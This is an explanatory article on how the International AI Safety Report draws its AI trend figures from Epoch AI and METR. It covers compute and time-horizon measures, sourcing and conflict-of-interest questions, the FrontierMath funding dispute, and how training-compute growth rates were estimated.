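# How the International AI Safety Report Uses Evidence from AI Forecasting Groups

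## The reports and the research groups behind their trend figures

The International AI Safety Report is a series of government-backed reviews of research on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind ChatGPT. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, chairs it. It aims to give governments a common account of what these systems can do, what risks they carry and how to manage them. Much of that account depends on how fast the technology is advancing, and for this the report relies largely on figures from a few specialist groups outside government and the AI companies. The two most important are Epoch AI, which tracks the resources that go into AI models, and METR, which measures the length of the tasks that AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step work with little supervision) can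 complete.

### Mandate and editions

The series began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where the countries present agreed to support a shared scientific report. An interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), followed six months later with 75 contributors. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had 96 contributors, and the second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), had more than 100. The UK government's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, jointly provide the secretariat.

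The writers have full discretion over the content. Governments and international bodies nominate members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on the drafts. For the interim report, the nominators were 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) joined them for the first full edition. For 2026, the phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations" combines the two groups. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count 29 countries and the same three international bodies, which matches the list printed in the report. The United States had a nominee on the first two panels but is not on the 2026 list.

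The editions present growth rates as findings, but none recommends a policy, so ministries have to work out the implications themselves.

The team published two short key updates between the two full editions. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a single annual report could not keep pace with the field. The exact dates below come from *First key update* (2025) and *Second key update* (2025), both by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, and from the press release for the 2026 edition, PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

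| Published | Edition | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Interim report | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and technical ways to reduce the risks |
| January 2025 | First full report | The same ground, with more on open-weight models (models that anyone can download) and on gaps in the evidence |
| 15 October 2025 | First Key Update | New capabilities and what they imply for risk |
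| 25 November 2025 | Second Key Update | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| 3 February 2026 | Second full report | "Emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities; bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects dropped |

No key update or new edition in the series appears to have come out since February 2026. The preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is easy to mistake for a sequel because Bengio co-chairs the panel. The report came out on 1 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The panel is a separate institution with a wider brief that includes human rights, culture and child safety. Bengio and his co-writers narrowed their 2026 edition partly to avoid duplicating the panel's work.

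The trend figures take up a small part of each report. They are in sections 2.3 and 2.4 of the interim version and section 1.3 of both full editions.

### What the figures count

Training a model means adjusting billions of numerical settings, called weights, until the model produces good outputs. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a fractional part. Bengio and colleagues warn that "compute" can also mean a processor's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second, or the chips themselves.

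By 2025 the largest training runs had probably used more than 10^26 FLOP. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, and in practice manages 40% of that, would need almost 8,000 years to do that much computation, while 30,000 of them working together would need a little over three months.

A government might care about the number of multiplications used to train a model because it is a rough leading indicator of the model's ability. Developers improve models through scaling, which means using more training compute and more data. Researchers have found that each tenfold increase in training compute tends to improve a model's performance by a predictable amount, and Bengio and colleagues write that this pattern has held while models grew by a factor of a million. This is only an observed pattern, though, and it could break down at sizes nobody has tried. It also predicts technical scores,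 not usefulness. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5, for example, even though the model had improved about as much as the scaling laws implied. Nor does the pattern account for inference scaling, a newer method that lets a trained model compute for longer on each problem.

Developers also get more performance from the same compute than they used to. Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance. If this year's methods reach last year's best score with a third of the FLOP, efficiency has tripled. The 2026 edition gives GPT-5 as an example. OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, but it scored higher on a range of benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models. Gains in compute and efficiency multiply, so a developer with five times last year's compute and methods three times as efficient can train a model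 that would have needed fifteen times last year's compute with last year's methods. Efficiency is much harder to measure than compute because researchers have to infer it by comparing many models of different dates, sizes and scores.

These three terms describe what goes into a model or how well a developer uses it. The time horizon describes what comes out. It is the length of task that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, where "length" means the time a skilled human needs for the same task. A two-hour time horizon does not mean that the agent works for two hours; it may finish in minutes. METR gets the number by fitting a curve to an agent's successes and failures on tasks of many lengths. In simplified form:

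P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the formula gives one half. On the same curve, a stricter success rate always gives a shorter horizon. It can be much shorter, so a time horizon means very little without its success rate. In the 2026 edition, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, the best agents had a horizon of just over two hours at 50% success and about 25 minutes at 80%.

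### From doubling times to yearly rates

The reports state some trends as a doubling time and others as a yearly multiple, so a reader who wants to compare them has to convert. A quantity that doubles every six months doubles twice in a year, and 2 × 2 = 4, so it grows 4x a year. In general, if the doubling time is T months, a year holds 12/T doublings and

yearly growth factor = 2^(12/T).

The task lengths that METR measures have doubled about every seven months, which is growth of about 3.3 times a year (2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3). According to the same edition, AI agents could reliably do coding tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. That is growth of at least threefold, about what the seven-month doubling time would produce.

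The doubling time in months is 12 divided by the base-2 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Growth of 5x a year is 2.32 doublings a year, or one every 5.2 months.

Small differences between annual growth rates become large over several years because the rates compound. At 4x a year, a quantity grows 1,024-fold in five years, and at 5x it grows 3,125-fold. Rounding a rate of 4x up to 5x therefore roughly triples a five-year projection.

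### Why the numbers had to come from outside

AI companies know exactly how much compute they use for training, and they used to publish the figure or enough information to calculate it. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, the amount of training text and the compute. Its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld all three, citing competition and safety. Bengio and colleagues write that some developers are highly transparent, but that the public and policymakers know little about how most of the advanced models are made. They accept that trade secrets sometimes justify withholding this information, and add that doing so makes independent study harder.

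Statistical offices count firms, jobs and investment, but none seems to have published a series on the compute used to train AI models. Governments were meanwhile writing training-compute thresholds into law. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required companies to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Legislators who set such thresholds need to know how many models will cross them and when. Company notifications could not have given the public this information because they went to officials in confidence.

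A small number of private researchers supplied the missing data series. Section 1.3 of the 2026 edition cites work by researchers at Epoch AI for the growth rates of training compute, algorithmic efficiency and training data, and cites METR for the trend in task length.

### Epoch AI

Epoch AI is a non-profit research institute that began in 2022 as a small team, led by Jaime Sevilla, collecting facts about machine-learning models. Its core product is still a public database that lists each model's release date, developer, size, training data and training compute.

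The staff fill it from papers, company announcements and technical documentation. Where a developer states the training compute, they record it. Where it does not, they estimate, usually in one of two ways. The first uses the size of the model and of its training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight per token. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model processes a token, then in about four more operations as the training software works out how to correct the weight. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. The second way multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they reached in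 practice.

If a company discloses neither set of inputs, the researchers use indirect evidence, such as how the model's benchmark scores compare with those of models whose compute they know. They then fit a trend line to the compute of leading models over time to get a growth rate. The method is sensible, and because the points span many orders of magnitude, a factor-of-two error in one model's compute barely moves the line. But the estimates are weakest for the newest models from the most secretive companies, and governments most want to know about those models.

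Epoch AI has since expanded the topics it covers, and the 2026 edition also cites it for the revenue of AI companies, the power capacity of large data centres, how OpenAI divides its compute between experiments and other uses, and scores on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI built to test models. Its researchers have been members of the writing group for all three reports.

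### METR

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, also dates from 2022. It started under Beth Barnes as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center in California, and became an independent non-profit at the end of 2023. It originally tested whether new models could do dangerous things on their own, such as acquiring money or copying themselves to other computers. The time horizon grew out of the same interest in how much an AI system can do without help.

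Epoch AI mostly gathers and reconstructs data on other groups' work, whereas METR produces its data by experiment. For its 2025 study of task length, METR assembled 170 tasks in software engineering and research, from quick jobs to projects of many hours. It timed skilled people on most of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest, then ran AI agents on the same tasks. Some of the models were public, and developers have sometimes given METR access to models before release. Because METR runs its own tests, it does not have to rely on what companies choose to publish about training. However, its results depend on which tasks it chooses and which people it times, and a different set could give a different time horizon.

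The 2026 edition also uses other measurements from METR. In one, AI agents did better than human experts on AI research problems when both had two hours, but worse when both had eight. METR also ran a pilot survey on whether AI progress might suddenly speed up, which collected people's opinions rather than test results.

### Other forecasting bodies in the 2026 edition

The 2026 edition adds forecasts and scenarios from outside these two groups. The Forecasting Research Institute asks a standing panel of experts for the probability of events such as AI reaching a given score on FrontierMath by 2030. The OECD wrote four scenarios for AI in 2030, from stalled progress to systems that match humans at all cognitive work, and called all four plausible. Forethought, a research organisation, analysed whether AI that automates AI research could set off runaway progress. The International Energy Agency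 is the source of the projection that by 2026 AI would use about as much electricity as Austria or Finland.

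## Choosing the writers and the sources

Peer review is slow compared with AI development. In 2022 Epoch AI's researchers posted a preprint, a paper put online before peer review, on whether developers will run out of text to train on. The peer-reviewed version followed at a conference in 2024. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out in between. If Bengio and his writers had waited for peer review, they would often have described models that were two years old. They therefore accepted preprints, company announcements and web pages if they were good enough.

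### The quality rule

In the introduction to the interim report, Bengio concedes that some sources have not passed peer review, because the field is moving quickly, but promises to cite only high-quality ones. He gives six criteria. A high-quality source

- makes an original contribution that advances the field
- engages comprehensively with the existing literature and interprets it accurately
- discusses possible objections to its claims in good faith
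- describes its methods clearly and discusses the choice of them critically
- makes the limitations of those methods clear
- has been influential in the scientific community.

The six criteria reasonably describe a good research paper, but the sections on trends also rely on other kinds of source. For the largest training run with a published compute figure, the writers cite an announcement by Inflection AI, the company that carried it out. For the daily running costs of OpenAI's systems they cite a news story in The Information, and for the power supply of a large data centre they cite a press release from the seller, Talen Energy. Companies aren't expected to discuss objections to their claims in a press release. These sources are usable for single facts about single companies, but they cannot have been chosen for meeting the six criteria.

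In the January 2025 edition, Bengio keeps the same six points but calls them "indicators" instead of criteria. He gives no reason, but the new word better describes what the writers were doing, since a good source can lack an indicator. For example, METR published its comparison of AI agents with human experts on AI research problems in late November 2024, and the writers stopped taking in new evidence on 5 December, so the study had only about two weeks to become influential. It was still worth citing because there was very little else like it. But with the softer word, the rule no longer clearly excludes anything. Neither edition gives a minimum number of points that a source has to meet, or shows how the writers judged any particular source.

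For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe a review process with more stages. Outside specialists read early drafts, and a combined draft then goes to the Expert Advisory Panel, to a group of senior advisers, and to representatives of companies and civil society.

All six points concern the quality of a source, not whether it supports the sentence that cites it. In the interim report, Bengio and his writers state that limited chip manufacturing has held back the growth of compute, and they give two references. One is a New York Times article about the shortage of AI chips. The other is *The FATE Landscape of Sign Language AI Datasets*, a paper about fairness and ethics in collections of sign-language data. This is almost certainly an error, perhaps caused by reference-management software. Bengio and his writers cite the paper again in the 2025 edition, this time for delays in the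 supply of chip components. By then, 33 outside organisations had reviewed the text. The mistake does not affect any growth rate, but it suggests that nobody checked every reference against its claim.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which people often hold up as a model for this series, has a stricter rule. It lets its writers use material from outside the journals, such as government and industry reports, but it excludes blogs and generally treats newspapers and magazines as invalid sources of scientific information. Under that rule, Bengio's writers would have lost their news stories and probably several Epoch AI studies, because Epoch AI published them on its blog. The rule is practical for climate scientists because they have thousands of journal articles to choose from, while people writing about AI training compute in 2024 had only a handful.

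### What the star marks

An asterisk in the reference list marks a source from an AI company. In the interim report, Bengio applies it to anything an AI company published and to any preprint with at least half its authors at an AI company. In the 2025 report, he restricts it to "for-profit" AI companies. He adds that the writers relied only on the affiliations printed on each publication, and that readers should not treat the marking as exhaustive.

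Readers should not treat the star as wholly accurate either. Talen Energy sells electricity, yet its press release has a star in 2024, which is gone by 2025. Epoch AI is a non-profit, yet one of its preprints has a star in the 2025 list. In that preprint, *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt*, four Epoch AI researchers tried to reproduce a well-known result by Google DeepMind. A reader who trusts the star will mistake this outside check on a company's research for research by a company.

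The definition leaves a larger gap. It counts authors only for preprints, so a paper by company staff can go without a star if a journal or conference publishes it. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, has no star, although most of its authors worked at Google. A paper in *Nature* in which Google DeepMind researchers used AI to find faster ways of multiplying matrices has no star either. Peer review is a reason to trust these papers more, but it doesn't change who employed their authors.

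The star also does not reflect funding. If an AI company pays a university or non-profit to do a study, and the outside group publishes it, the study gets no star. Research that depends on money from a philanthropist with strong views about AI gets no star either. Both cases matter for the trend figures because Epoch AI and METR are non-profits that depend on outside funding.

### Writers who were also sources

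Tamay Besiroglu, then associate director of Epoch AI, was one of 16 people in the writing group for the interim report. In the trend sections, Bengio and the group cite seven Epoch AI works. Besiroglu and Anson Ho, also of Epoch AI, co-wrote four of them, which cover the growth of training compute, the supply of text data, the progress of algorithms, and the physical limits on the energy efficiency of chips.

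Ho joined Besiroglu in the January 2025 edition's writing group, which had 29 members including the lead writer. Bengio and the group cite at least 13 Epoch AI sources in the section on future capabilities. Besiroglu co-wrote six of these and Ho four.

Besiroglu left Epoch AI in 2025 to co-found Mechanize, a start-up that builds environments for training AI systems to do office work, and he is not on the 2026 list. Ho is the only one of the 33 writers who is listed under Epoch AI. He belongs to the general writing group, which ranks below the lead writers, the chapter leads and the "core writers". The informal reviewers include Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, and Marius Hobbhahn, who wrote the original compute paper with Sevilla, Besiroglu, Ho and others and now runs a different organisation. Forethought, another source for the 2026 edition, has two people in the writing group, Tom Davidson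 and Rose Hadshar.

Nobody from METR has been in any of the three groups. Its closest link is Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. He was a senior adviser on the interim report until he took a job at the US government's AI Safety Institute.

Experts who review their own field nearly always cite themselves, and Bengio's writers did too. Bengio is the first author of the paper that the interim report cites for the view that more compute could lead to broadly human-level AI. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, a writer on all three reports, co-wrote one of the main papers on whether new abilities appear suddenly as models grow. It would also have been odd to exclude the people who had measured training compute from work on a chapter about it.

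Besiroglu and Ho were the writers best placed to spot a weakness in Epoch AI's methods, but they also had the most reason to overlook it. That would matter less if readers could see that somebody else had assessed those papers. The contributor lists give each person's affiliation but do not show who drafted or checked each section, so readers cannot tell how much, if any, of the text about Epoch AI's estimates Besiroglu wrote.

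### How many references come from the two groups

The table compares the references in the trend sections of the first two reports. It counts each numbered reference once, however often the writers cite it, including those in footnotes and captions. A reference belongs to Epoch AI or METR if the group published it or its researchers wrote it as part of their work there. The 2025 figures for the two groups are minimums because they leave out the last ten references in the section (numbers 261 to 270).

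| | Interim report, sections 2.3 and 2.4 | January 2025 report, section 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| All references | 111 | 154 |
| Epoch AI | 7 | at least 13 |
| METR | 0 | at least 1 |
| Starred | 33 | 61 |

Two of the 13 Epoch AI references in 2025 are the preprint and the conference version of the same paper on text data, so the references cover 12 works.

On these numbers, Epoch AI looks like a minor source, with 6% of the references in 2024 and about 8% in 2025. AI companies provide far more, and their share rose from 30% to 40%. But six of the 33 starred references in the interim report are trivial company web pages that appear only in footnotes, and most of these pages announce partnerships.

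A count of references is a poor guide to how much the writers relied on each source. Most of the references in these sections concern benchmarks, synthetic data, or whether language models can really reason, and a dozen papers may support a single paragraph. The growth rates usually rest on one or two papers each. In the interim report, Bengio and his writers take the growth of training compute from one Epoch AI paper, the growth of training datasets from Epoch AI's database, and the rate of algorithmic progress in language models from another Epoch AI paper. For the falling cost of computation, they cite Epoch AI and a paper by Diane Coyle and Lucy Hampton in *Telecommunications Policy*. Without the seven Epoch AI references, most of the text could stay, but the list of growth rates at the top would lose most of its support. The 2026 edition still relies on Epoch AI for these rates.

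Only two of the seven Epoch AI references in 2024, and two of the 13 in 2025, had been peer-reviewed in the form the writers cited. But in both years, one of those two was the paper behind the growth rate for training compute, which is the most important number. The projections to 2030 have weaker support, since their main source is a long study that Epoch AI published on its own website.

### Who pays Epoch AI and METR

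Epoch AI's largest funder has been Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Open Philanthropy's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy has for years considered advanced AI a possible cause of catastrophe, and it paid for research on when such AI might arrive. Epoch AI also does some paid work for clients, which have included OpenAI.

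METR relies mostly on donations. The largest, about $17 million, came through the Audacious Project, which brings wealthy donors together. METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it uses free access to their models and free computing credits, and it needs their goodwill to test a model before release. Open Philanthropy funded the Alignment Research Center in 2022, when METR was still part of it. It has also been a major funder of the Forecasting Research Institute, whose expert surveys appear in the 2026 edition.

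Several of the bodies behind the reports' forward-looking evidence have shared a funder, Open Philanthropy. There is no sign that it has told anyone what to find. Epoch AI's researchers have annoyed some people who worry about AI risk by arguing that highly capable AI is further off than those people think. Ege Erdil, for instance, made a case for "multi-decade" timelines on Epoch AI's website in 2025. Open Philanthropy is more likely to have influenced which questions were studied. Its staff were interested in forecasting AI from trends in compute, and there is now good data on those trends, while nobody has spent comparable sums on measuring, for example, how often companies abandon AI projects.

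### FrontierMath

Epoch AI's work for OpenAI became known through FrontierMath, a benchmark that Epoch AI released in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped create it. Many of the problems would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI kept nearly all the problems secret so that developers could not train on them. The best models of the time solved fewer than 2%. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, was the first author of the accompanying paper, and Besiroglu and Ho were co-authors. The paper did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for the work.

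On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, a model it had not yet released, had solved about 25% of the problems. On the same day Epoch AI posted a revised version of the paper with a line thanking OpenAI for its support in creating the benchmark. Few people noticed until the middle of January, when a contractor for Epoch AI, posting on the internet forum LessWrong as Meemi, complained that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's involvement. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, wrote on X that six of the main contributors had not known that OpenAI would have exclusive access to the benchmark. Most of the six were not sure they would have taken part if they had known.

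Besiroglu replied on LessWrong that Epoch AI had made a mistake. He said it had not been free to disclose the partnership until around the time of the o3 launch, and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, but wrote that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on them and that Epoch AI was holding some material back to test models independently. Epoch AI later said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, but would not see the solutions to 50 of them.

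Glazer thought the o3 score was probably genuine, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for it before running its own test. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it. The difference shows how much a score can depend on who runs the test and how. The earlier score may still have been correct, because the released model was different, OpenAI had probably let the earlier one compute for longer, and the set of problems had changed.

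The clearest case of what the star system misses is the FrontierMath result in the first full edition, which Bengio published on 29 January 2025. The result is in the chart that goes with his last-minute note on o3, and he credits Glazer's paper and Epoch AI in the caption. He does not mention in the caption or the note that OpenAI, whose model the chart is about, had paid for the benchmark. Neither source has a star, but nothing else in the caption has one either, including the items by OpenAI. A star would have been wrong under the report's own definition anyway, because Epoch AI is a non-profit and few if any of the paper's authors worked for an AI company.

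In the same note, Bengio discusses DeepSeek's R1 model, which the Chinese company released on 20 January, so he was still editing the text after the dispute had broken out and had time to add a sentence. Two of the benchmark's authors were in his writing group. There is no public record of whether they had told him about the contract or when they became free to do so.

The FrontierMath contract is a concern because Epoch AI accepted it while its staff were helping to write an independent report for governments, and its terms barred Epoch AI from naming the client. Readers of the report could not have known this, and an affiliation next to a name would not have told them. However, the growth rates for compute, data and algorithms do not depend on FrontierMath, and it is hard to see how a contract to write mathematics problems would bias a database of training runs. FrontierMath is also only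 one of several benchmarks in the chart.

### What critics have said

There is little published criticism of the reports' choice of trend sources. The interim report includes two statements of disagreement from the Expert Advisory Panel, both by Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. He thought the tone was too negative and asked for more on how AI affects society and human rights, but he did not object to the sources. The most pertinent remarks come from Bengio, who wrote in a closing note that the next edition should cover more of the scientific literature. He also wanted the writers to be more explicit, in some cases, about how convincing a piece of research is, given its methods.

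Critics have said more about the groups and the community around them. Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe a community that grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. They examine its web forums, AI forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argue that these four activities reinforce one another and that its members have carried its assumptions into companies, universities and government. Their paper came out before the interim report and so does not discuss it, but Epoch AI, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute all have ties to the community they describe. In 2025 Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two long-standing sceptics about current AI, attacked the method behind METR's graph of task lengths. They were also writing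 about the group rather than Bengio's use of it.

Some of these criticisms fit the reports better than others. The growth rates come from a narrow circle, and much of the work is in preprints or on web pages, but the discussion of what the rates mean draws on a wider range of people. Bengio and his writers cite Melanie Mitchell, Yann LeCun and Judea Pearl for the view that more compute will not be enough, and none of the three belongs to the community that Ahmed and her colleagues describe. These sceptics dispute whether a hundred times more compute will bring human-like reasoning, but they have not produced rival measurements and leave it to Epoch AI to estimate how much compute there is.

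Bengio defends using work without peer review on the grounds that the field moves too fast to wait, and for the trend figures this argument is hard to rebut. No peer-reviewed series on training compute was as current as Epoch AI's. Even Stanford's AI Index, a widely used annual survey of the field, takes its figures on training compute from Epoch AI. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues posted their paper on algorithmic progress in March 2024, the interim report cited it in May, and a leading conference published it that December. If the report's writers had insisted on peer review, they would have had to wait another seven months to cite it.

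Epoch AI also lets others check its work. Anyone can download its database of models, look up the source for an estimate, remove doubtful entries and fit the trend again, which is more than most company publications allow. Checking is harder when a model's developer discloses nothing, because the public can see Epoch AI's guess but has nothing to compare it with. The public can't check FrontierMath this way, because a benchmark of this kind stops working once its problems are public.

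Bengio recruited people who disagree about AI. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, was a senior adviser on all three reports. Sayash Kapoor, who worked with Narayanan at Princeton, joined the writing group for 2025 and 2026. The two wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI, and their 2024 essay *AI scaling myths* argued that people were reading too much into scaling trends. Their presence makes it less likely that an obvious overstatement got through, but it does not mean that they endorse the figures, since every edition has a disclaimer saying that the text does not represent the views of any particular contributor. Kapoor also joined after the sources for the interim report had been chosen, and most of those sources stayed in the later editions.

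### Keeping the companies out, then letting them in

Bengio writes that, for the interim report, he and his colleagues "intentionally excluded input from private sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest". The writers, the advisers and the panel gave comments, as did a few other experts and civil society organisations.

Bengio did not apply this consistently. The Expert Advisory Panel commented on the full draft, and its members included Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Group, which has its own AI research division, and Dominic Ligot of CirroLytix, a data analytics company. The acknowledgements also give special thanks to Dan Hendrycks, who runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety but was also advising xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Kitano and Ligot were nominated by Japan and the Philippines and were there for their governments, not their employers, which may be all Bengio meant by "representatives".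 But a government nomination does not remove a conflict of interest that comes from a person's job.

The exclusion also applied only to people, and nearly a third of the references in the trend sections came from AI companies. Bengio acknowledges in the same note that the writers cite company research. They could hardly have avoided it, because the companies had done the main experiments on how performance improves with compute. OpenAI's papers helped to shape the argument, but OpenAI could not comment on the draft, so an employee who spotted a mistake in how the writers had used one of those papers had no formal way to tell them before publication.

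In the same note, Bengio said he would invite evidence from companies and civil society for the next edition. The January 2025 report lists 14 companies and 19 civil society organisations that reviewed it. The companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, but not OpenAI. The 2026 list has 18 companies, including OpenAI, and 30 civil society organisations.

This let outsiders check the text and let the companies correct mistakes about their own models. It also let the companies argue for wording that suited them, which Bengio had wanted to prevent in 2024. The IPCC deals with this problem by publishing its reviewers' comments and its authors' responses. Bengio's team publishes the reviewers' names but not the changes they asked for.

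## Stating growth rates for compute, chips, energy and cost

The interim report and the first full edition both open their trend sections with a short list of yearly growth rates. The first is for training compute, at 4x a year. This figure is based partly on estimates, because Epoch AI has had to infer the compute used for many of the most important models from whatever facts have become public.

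### Estimating compute that a company keeps secret

Epoch AI's two formulas, one based on model size and training data and the other on chips and time, still work for a secretive company's model if somebody leaks the inputs. In July 2023 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, published details of GPT-4's training that OpenAI has never confirmed. On this account, OpenAI used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can do at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second, and SemiAnalysis put the utilisation (the share of that top speed that the chips reached in practice) at 32% to 36%. With the middle of each range, the sum is

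25,000 chips × 95 days × 86,400 seconds × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The same leak allows the other calculation. GPT-4 reportedly consists of many sub-networks, only a few of which work on any given token. The number that belongs in the formula is therefore the weights in use per token, about 280 billion, and not the total of about 1.8 trillion. The training data came to about 13 trillion tokens:

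6 × 2.8 × 10^11 × 1.3 × 10^13 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

Anyone who put in the total number of weights by mistake would get an answer more than six times too high.

Epoch AI estimates in *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (2024) that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The agreement between the two calculations is weaker support than it seems, because both use inputs from the same leak. For many models, there is no leak. Utilisation alone then makes the estimate quite uncertain, since it commonly ranges from 30% to 50% in large training runs, and the number of chips may also be a guess based on a press release.

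The International AI Safety Report warns in the caption to its chart of training compute that an estimate may be off by a factor of two, or by a factor of five if the model is recent and its developer has kept the details secret. OpenAI kept GPT-4's details secret, and a factor of five puts its training compute between 4 × 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP lies inside that range, so an official who took the caption literally could not tell from the estimate whether GPT-4 exceeded the threshold.

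The January 2025 edition kept the warning. The 2026 edition uses a newer chart from Epoch AI and leaves the error factors out of the caption, which says only that the largest runs have "likely exceeded" 10^26 FLOP. The caption should have kept them, because the same edition complains that the public knows little about how most advanced models are made.

### Where the 4x came from

The rate goes back to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), by Jaime Sevilla and five co-authors. They collected training compute figures for 123 notable systems, going back to the 1950s, and fitted trend lines. Compute doubled roughly every 20 months until about 2010, and roughly every six months after that, which is 4x a year. They separately analyzed the very large models that companies began to build around 2015, whose compute grew more slowly, doubling about every ten months, or 2.3x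 a year.

The body of the interim report accurately states that the average compute used to train machine learning models has doubled about every six months, or grown about 4x a year. The 2025 edition applies the same 4x to "cutting-edge" and "flagship" models, still citing the 2022 paper. But in that paper, Sevilla and his co-authors measured 4x for notable models in general and found slower growth for the largest ones. Many small academic models count as notable under Epoch AI's later definition, which requires a paper with more than 1,000 citations, a record score on a well-known benchmark, historical importance or many users.

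The example that goes with the rate has a similar problem. Both editions illustrate the growth of compute with a ten-billion-fold increase between 2010 and 2023, but thirteen years at 4x a year would give only a 67-million-fold increase. The example's figure is about 150 times larger because it compares ordinary notable models from 2010 with the largest models from 2023.

### How much the rate depends on the sample

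Epoch AI's 2024 study, by Sevilla and Edu Roldán, updated the 2022 paper with three times as many compute estimates. It appeared at the end of May 2024, just too late for the interim report but six months before the writers of the first full edition stopped taking in evidence. Sevilla and Roldán fitted the trend to several groups of models:

| Models | Period | Growth a year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
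| Notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x |
| Notable models | February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x | 1.5x to 11.8x |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x |
| Frontier models, without two AlphaGo systems | after 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x |
| Frontier models, with the AlphaGo systems | after 2018 | 3.3x | 2.8x to 4.1x |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x |
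| Ten largest language models at any time | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x |

A model counts as "frontier" here if it was among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. For these models, 4x a year is too low an estimate of growth over the whole period and falls outside the 90% interval. Over 14 years, growth of 5.3x a year produces about 50 times as much compute as growth of 4x.

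However, frontier growth seems to have slowed around 2018. Sevilla and Roldán suggest, without much confidence, that researchers in the early 2010s were using far less compute than was available to them, and caught up quickly once they saw that bigger models worked. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP they needed dedicated clusters of chips, which take longer to build. The best estimate since 2018 is 4.2x, so Bengio's 4x for cutting-edge models is about right for recent years, but he applies it to the last decade.

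The 4.2x rate depends in turn on leaving out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing programs from Google DeepMind. There is a decent reason for this, since most of their training compute went into simulating games to learn from. Including them lowers the recent rate to 3.3x. Sevilla and Roldán calculated the intervals by refitting the trend to 1,000 random resamples of the data, so the intervals reflect chance in the data but not the decision to exclude the two programs. The uncertainty about recent frontier growth is therefore wider than any single interval in the table.

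The rate for language models was very high because they started small in 2017. They had caught up with the largest AI models of any kind by about 2020, and their growth then fell to roughly 5x a year. Sevilla and Roldán found similar rates for individual companies, with 5x a year for the top models of both OpenAI and Google DeepMind and 7x for Meta's, though the uncertainty intervals were wide.

Epoch AI recommends summarising the recent trend as 4x to 5x a year. Sevilla and Roldán checked this range by projecting forward from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. At 4x a year, the largest model would use 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and at 5x it would use 3 × 10^25. Their estimate for GPT-4 falls between these two figures, and their estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra, released that December, falls between the projections for that month.

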